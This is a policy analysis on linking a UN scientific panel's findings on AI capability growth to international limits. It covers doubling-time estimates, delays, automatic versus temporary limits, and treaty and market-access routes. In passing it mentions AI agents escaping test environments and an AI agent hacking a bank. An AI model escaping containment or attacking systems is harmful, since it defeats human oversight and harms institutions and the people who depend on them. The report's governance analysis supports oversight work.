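Estimates of *d* have fallen quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, gave roughly seven months, based on the previous six years. In January, METR had calculated that its time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (range 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. The UN Panel's July report showed a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. For hacking tasks, the UK institute cut its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Two new models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

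The table uses METR's 131 days as the main estimate, with a slower and a faster one for comparison. It allows 60 days for an emergency brief, about the time the UN Panel took to publish its brief on the Hugging Face breach.

| Link | Delay | Growth if *d* is 7 months | Growth if *d* is 131 days | Growth if *d* is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brief | 60 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
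| Annual report | 1 year | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| Treaty cycle like the ozone assessments | 4 years | About 120 times | About 2,300 times | About 87,000 times |

No one can say whether the trend will last four years, so the figures for that period are not forecasts. But they show that, even on the slowest estimate, a four-year cycle would be useless for setting a limit on capability. A time horizon seven times as long also does not make a model seven times as dangerous, since some dangers may appear suddenly when a model becomes able to complete the last step of an attack.

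The annual figure is the worst case, in which a capability appears just after the experts have finished their report. If a capability appears halfway through the year, the wait is six months and the measure grows 2.6 times. Any time governments take to respond adds to the delay. If they had six months to respond to an annual report, the longest delay would be 18 months and the measure would grow about 18 times. Shorter deadlines for governments could therefore help as much as more frequent reports.

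Governments can compensate for a delay by setting the trigger lower. Suppose they want a rule in force before any model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, and time horizons double every 131 days. If the link takes 60 days, they could set the trigger at 29 hours. If it takes a year, they would have to set it at just under six hours, where it would affect many more harmless models. These false alarms would be bad for the developers who might otherwise welcome a slow procedure.

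Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to calculate a time horizon and skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all. Governments could not base a 60-day link on such tests unless they paid for more testers.

### Four responses of increasing strength

A finding too weak to justify a ban can still justify a less burdensome response. The four responses below differ mainly in how much harm a mistake would do and in what happens if governments cannot agree.

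| Response | Evidence that could start it | Cost if the finding is wrong | If governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | A finding by the UN Panel | Officials' time | The public record shows who missed the deadline |
| Extra testing | One positive test, or computing power above a threshold | Testers' fees and perhaps a few weeks | The tests go ahead |
| Temporary limit | Two independent positive tests, or a serious incident | Lost sales and benefits for a fixed period | The limit lapses |
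| Automatic limit | A measured threshold agreed in advance | Lost sales and benefits until someone lifts the limit | The limit stays |

A duty to respond suits findings about a whole industry, such as the one on developers' goodwill, which no test of a single model could confirm. The duty does not restrict anyone, so governments could accept it before agreeing on thresholds.

Extra testing is often worth far more than it costs. In the invented example, one positive result left the probability of danger slightly too low to justify a €2 billion delay. A second test costing €10 million would identify the 26 of 116 versions for which the delay was worthwhile. Developers would lose little if testers could start before release, as the conditional treaty proposes.

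A temporary limit gives governments time to check an alarming result. They might restrict a model to vetted customers for 60 days and renew the restriction only if new evidence supported it. A restriction based on a mistaken finding would then not stay in place just because nobody reviewed it. But the deadline gives the developer a reason to stall until the 60 days run out. Governments could pause the 60-day period while a company withholds data that testers have asked for.

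A limit lasting seven days would not allow enough time for a second test, while one lasting a year would do much of the damage of a permanent ban, since the model would probably be obsolete by the end.

### The case for and against automatic limits

Speed is the best argument for letting a limit take effect without a further decision. METR estimates that the measure doubles every 131 days, so it would grow by a factor of 2.6 during six months of negotiation. Automatic limits would also spare officials from confronting a powerful company just before a launch, when lobbying is most intense. Developers would know the conditions years in advance and could design their models and release plans to meet them. The original ozone treaty is a precedent, since its cut to 50 per cent would go ahead unless a large majority stopped it.

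Imprecise measurement is the main reason for caution about automatic limits. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from under three hours to over twelve, so whether a six-hour limit applied could depend largely on chance. Developers would also aim for scores just below the limit, which would make the scores a worse guide to what their models can do. Scientists would also face the strongest pressure to change their wording if limits were automatic.

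A limit can also do harm when the measurement is correct. The ability to find unknown software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws. The UK institute reports that defenders have made significant advances with recent models. If an automatic rule withdrew the best model from everyone, criminals could continue with other models while hospitals and banks lost a useful defence. An official could make an exception for defenders, but a fixed rule would allow one only if its drafters had provided for it.

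These objections are much weaker when the automatic consequence is access for testers or publication of a safety case. A mistake then does little harm, and a delay could make the tests too late to be useful. For a restriction on sales, a reasonable compromise is a short automatic limit that lapses unless governments renew it. The limit would start without delay, when uncertainty is greatest, and governments would have to take responsibility for extending it.

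The strength of the limit would then depend largely on the voting rule for renewal. If renewal needed consensus, the developer's home government could end any restriction after 60 days by voting against renewal. If the restriction continued until a majority voted to lift it, that government would have to persuade other governments that the model was safe, and it might refuse to join an agreement with that rule.

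## Routes open to governments, and the states that could block them

A refusal to join would matter most if it came from the United States or China. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to UN Panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Some routes to a link need the consent of both governments, while others don't need the consent of either.

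### What governments will decide in 2027

The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the review takes place in September, so diplomats will have about four months to make a vague text more definite.

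The review matters more than the Global Dialogue because governments can use it to change mandates. They could ask states to respond to the UN Panel's reports, give the Panel new tasks, or close it down. They also need to decide the future of the Global Dialogue. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more meeting of the Dialogue, while the Panel's experts serve until February 2029. If governments renewed only the Panel, the experts would lose the meeting at which they present their report.

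Someone must first decide what the review covers. The President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators to run it, and Schoemaker (2026) warns in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that this little-noticed choice could settle the UN's role in advance. A narrow review would examine only the Compact's own paragraphs, while a broad one could also examine arrangements outside the UN, such as the Hiroshima reports and the network of AI safety institutes. Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, favours a broad review and wants governments to review one another's performance. A narrow review could still renew the Panel, but it would be poorly suited to connecting the Panel's findings to promises that companies have made elsewhere.

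A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January, but governments had not yet chosen one when Guterres spoke in Barbados in late November. The successor cannot make commitments for states, but will recommend the next list of experts if the Panel survives. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, want the successor to build on the preliminary report and on Guterres's other projects, including a fund for AI and a pledge on child safety.

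Switzerland also hosts an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it alongside the meeting in New York. Developers made most of their voluntary promises at earlier summits in this series, so they may make new ones in Geneva.

### Requests and results in Bridgetown

At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety on 23 November 2026, Guterres gave governments a year to agree on a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the full wording. Speaking to reporters at the close, Guterres asked governments only to "begin discussions", which they could do by holding one meeting.

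The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also help countries that cannot afford them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described it three days earlier as something governments could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

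The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and no government committed to joining talks on the framework. The summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share. These are also requests, and they mostly concern access to AI.

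The Compact review would be a natural place to approve a framework, since it comes about two months before Guterres's deadline. But governments would have to start negotiating early in 2027, when he will no longer be in office to press them.

### What the main governments want

In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the UN Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, who called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and that Washington would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

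The United States objects to UN authority but still takes part in international meetings, and it seems willing to accept texts that require nothing of its companies. It let the Assembly create the Panel without a vote in 2025. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration with China and 84 other countries, though critics found that text too generic to protect the public, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. In Geneva, a White House adviser spoke about adopting AI and economic growth. The administration also runs Pax Silica, a 24-signatory group that works on supply chains for chips and AI.

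China presents itself as a supporter of the UN and of poorer countries. At a summit with Trump in Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that both countries should ensure AI "is always under human control". Two months earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body that does not make rules. Tanner and colleagues heard from some participants that it offered few clear commitments. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says that China promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference in the talks on the Compact. Those principles are much easier to reconcile with aid for developing countries than with foreign testers examining a Chinese model.

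The European Union's representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU also has its own AI law to protect, so it has reason to want similar rules in other countries.

Developing countries care most about gaining the means to build and govern AI. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in July, said that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, while most others put safety first. A proposal that only restrained developers in rich countries would offer most governments little, so its supporters will probably have to add money or computing power.

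Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to give their views on "the rules that affect them". She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it could oblige |
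|---|---|---|
| General Assembly duty to respond | A majority of the states voting | Nobody in law, though every member could be asked to reply |
| Negotiated framework with the UN Panel as assessor | In practice, nearly every government | Governments that endorse it, politically |
| Framework convention with protocols | Each state, separately for each treaty | States that ratify |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The states that have joined it | The same states |
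| Market-access group | The members' own legislatures or regulators | Any developer that sells to them |
| National law | One legislature | That country's regulators and the companies it covers |

The UN Security Council could in theory bind every member state at once, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

### A General Assembly request for answers

The General Assembly could act fastest. A group of states would draft a resolution inviting every government to respond to the main findings of each annual report by a set date. The Secretary-General would publish the replies and a list of governments that had sent none. Most Assembly decisions need only a simple majority of the states present and voting, although decisions to spend money from the UN budget need two thirds.

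The Assembly made a similar request in December 2024, when it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI. Usually only a minority of members answer such requests, partly because many foreign ministries have nobody to write the answers. A five-question form would help, as would limiting the detailed questions to states that are home to frontier developers. But the second option would single out the United States and China, and China might then vote against the resolution as well.

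The UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to impose such a duty, so this would be an accountable commitment only for governments that chose to accept it. The International Labour Organization's founding treaty contains a stronger version. Member states must bring each new labour convention before parliament, or whichever authority can act on it, within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases. They need not ratify it, but they must report what they did and, when asked, explain what prevents ratification.

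The United States could not stop an Assembly resolution, as its defeat by 115 votes in February shows, but it could choose not to reply. Being listed among the governments that did not reply would do it very little harm, since it has already publicly rejected the UN's role. Replies from other governments might be more useful. If 60 of them wrote that they lacked access to safety tests of the models their hospitals were using, developers would find it harder to say that customers were satisfied.

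### A framework that names the UN Panel

Guterres did not specify what form his framework would take. The most detailed proposal came earlier, from Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in the Norway-funded paper *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They want governments to negotiate a single "Roadmap" with six annexes. Under the first, the UN Panel and regulators would develop a common way to test frontier models, with shared risk categories, minimum levels of transparency and thresholds for disclosure. The others cover reliable information, access to computing power, government use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and the design of international institutions.

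Combining these subjects makes possible a bargain in which developing countries support the annex on testing in return for the one on computing power. But a dispute over elections and online platforms, which the second annex covers, could delay an agreement on testing that governments might otherwise accept.

Camelli and de Mooij hoped to develop the Roadmap across the first two Global Dialogues, but they describe the Dialogue as a format without negotiations. Governments would therefore need a separate mandate to negotiate. They could include one in the common understandings in May and confirm it, with a deadline, at the Compact review in September. Negotiators would then write the text, and the Assembly could endorse it. The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so even a mandate will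 be difficult to agree on.

The UN Panel's role would also have to change, because its mandate does not cover designing tests and its co-chairs have declined to recommend policy for fear of politicising the evidence. It would be simpler to let the AI safety institutes write the tests and ask the Panel to assess each year whether they still detected the dangers found in the latest research. The Panel could do this without recommending anything. The framework would oblige the institutes to respond and to explain publicly why they kept any test the Panel had found unreliable.

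If governments insist on consensus, the United States can demand wording that its companies already satisfy. A text adopted by vote will be stricter but will have no force in the United States, where most frontier models come from. The stricter text is probably still more useful than an empty one that the United States accepts, because importing countries could write the common test into their own rules.

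### A convention first, protocols later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and creates a regular conference of its parties. The parties then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties containing the specific limits. Each state consents separately to the convention and to any protocol it wishes to join, so a cautious government can join the convention without knowing what the limits will be.

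For AI, the convention might oblige parties to report serious incidents, give the UN Panel the data it needs and reply to its findings. A first protocol could require outside testing. The convention would name the Panel, so the Panel's reports would go to a body that, unlike the Global Dialogue, has the power to negotiate new obligations.

The time this takes varies widely. The ozone convention of March 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, and it took effect in January 1989. The climate process took far longer. The General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990 and governments adopted the climate convention within 18 months, but its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005.

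The delay over Kyoto came partly from its rule on entry into force. The protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, refused to ratify. Russia accounted for another 17 per cent, which left the other countries with about 47 per cent, so the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified.

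A similar rule based on computing power would be a serious mistake. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could stop a treaty from taking effect under any threshold above 25 per cent. Negotiators should instead require a fixed number of ratifications, say 30, from any states.

An American president who wanted to join would still need the approval of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty of this kind. The United States signed the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. China ratifies UN treaties more readily, but it would probably resist inspections. A convention without either country could still gain members later, as others have, if its existing members gave developers a reason to comply in the meantime.

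### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention, in May 2024. Parties must make sure activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

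The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Its conference of the parties can then propose amendments, discuss new technical developments and recommend how parties should interpret the treaty. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and at intervals after that, in a form the conference decides.

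The conference could easily use this last power to make a link, by adding a question to the reporting form about what each party has changed in response to the UN Panel's latest report. No state would have to ratify anything new. Creating a stricter duty would take much longer, because it would require an amendment, which the Council of Europe's ministers must approve and every party must then accept.

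The convention is weaker on companies than on governments. A party must address risks from private developers, but it can do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, so the escapes from test environments in 2026 might not be covered unless the tests could interfere with human rights.

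The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but a signature does not oblige it to carry out the treaty. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation, with the parties' unanimous consent. The EU and the United Kingdom have signed, and because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the treaty could reach at least one frontier laboratory. But most countries would have no seat at the conference, and a link made there would do little for the developing countries that want a voice through the UN.

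### A group of countries that controls access to its markets

Norway and Finland have already gathered states that could form a smaller group. In September 2026 they issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission had signed it at its launch, and 32 states had signed by 20 November. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents.

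The third and most ambitious request is that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would only require governments to meet. The leaders do not say who would decide that a model had crossed one, and they do not mention the UN Panel. Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch.

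Signing a call does not close a market to anyone. President Macron went further in his message to Bridgetown, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. To do this, a group of countries would need to take several steps:

1. Agree on a test, and on how the UN Panel's findings can lead to a change in it.
2. Write the requirement into each member's law or, more quickly, into its rules on government purchases.
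3. Accept one another's results, so that a developer needs to pass only once.
4. Decide what happens to models that fail or that nobody has tested.

Eight of the 20 launch states belong to the EU, where the AI Act already governs general-purpose models, so they would have to act largely through EU institutions. The other 12 could act separately.

This route does not need the consent of a developer's home state. A company would comply if refusing would cost it more than complying. Suppose a developer earns €3 billion a year in the group's countries, and the tests, including the delay to each release, cost it €300 million. It should comply if it expects to lose more than a tenth of those earnings by refusing. A developer could easily stop selling in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but Mottley's condition of sale would be hard to refuse if 30 countries put it in their contracts.

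The main danger is that the home state could retaliate by imposing tariffs or, more seriously, restricting access to its best models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica already want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, because the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June and backed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September. They would take a considerable risk by shutting out an American developer.

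A group could reduce that risk by starting with a requirement that American companies have already accepted in principle, such as an independent audit, and asking only for a published summary. It would also have to apply the test to Chinese models. Several firms are already turning to Chinese models where American models are less accessible or more expensive, so a rule aimed only at American developers would mainly help their competitors.

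### National laws that use the Panel's findings

A national parliament can require its government to respond to the panel without waiting for other countries to act. The United Kingdom created a similar duty for climate in 2008. An independent committee reports to Parliament on the country's progress each summer, and the government must respond to its points in writing by mid-October, though ministers can reject the advice.

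An AI law could require a regulator to state publicly, within three months of each UN Panel report, whether the findings had changed its rules and why. It could also refer to the findings when defining a company's duties, for example by requiring developers to test for any risk the Panel had described as well established. Giving every future finding automatic legal effect would be unwise, because legislators would be handing power to 40 people they did not choose, and courts in some countries might object.

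Scientific reports have already influenced law in the United States and China, which host most frontier developers. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has a law on frontier AI called SB 53. Its reporting rules draw on the International AI Safety Report and a study by the state's own experts, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants in the same discussion said that the International AI Safety Report's risk categories, such as misuse and malfunction, also appear in Chinese law.

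These examples matter because neither the US nor the Chinese government had to accept an international obligation. They are not yet links, because the legislators chose to use the science once and do not have to consult the next report. California comes closest, because a state agency must review each year whether the law's definitions need updating. The legislature could add the UN Panel's reports to the evidence that the agency must consider. Congress could still override the state, and in China the government would decide how much weight to give the science.

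National laws are also uneven. A country without a regulator has no body it can require to respond to the panel's findings, and a developer facing 40 different rules may follow those of the largest markets and ignore the rest. The panel's experts could help by wording their findings so that regulators in different countries can use them in the same way.

### Whether powerless bodies can still matter

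Chatham House, a British think tank, called the UN's new arrangements "mostly powerless" when the General Assembly created them. It cited uncertain funding, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. It also doubted that the institutions could keep up with the technology. After Bridgetown, The Express Tribune described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China both want to be ahead.

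Events since 2025 have mostly supported this view. The UN Panel has had to ask for money to meet in person, and the Geneva meeting did not take up its finding on developers' control of safety evidence. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving models with downloadable weights. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to open a channel for talks on AI, with a second exchange planned for November, but analysts in the article expected only modest steps. A private understanding between the two governments would also leave the other UN members with no say.

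Chatham House also argues that a body without power can still set an agenda and establish non-binding norms that influence governments. One participant at Brookings compared the UN's most plausible role to that of a conductor, who coordinates existing institutions without replacing them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, so the meeting gave them their first agenda on the subject.

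It is hard to show that the UN has influenced anyone's agenda so far. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017, but they would have heard about the subject without a UN panel. Norway and Finland published their call on the same day the experts published their brief on escaping AI agents, so the brief can hardly have prompted it. The incidents themselves and warnings from the companies are a better explanation.

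Agenda-setting also takes time and depends on someone with power taking up the idea. Small island states pressed for 1.5°C for years before the scientists' dialogue gave them an official document to cite. The UN Panel's reports could serve the same purpose for a government that wants to justify an AI testing rule to its trading partners. If governments include independent testing in their common understandings at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, that will be an early sign that the agenda, at least, has changed.
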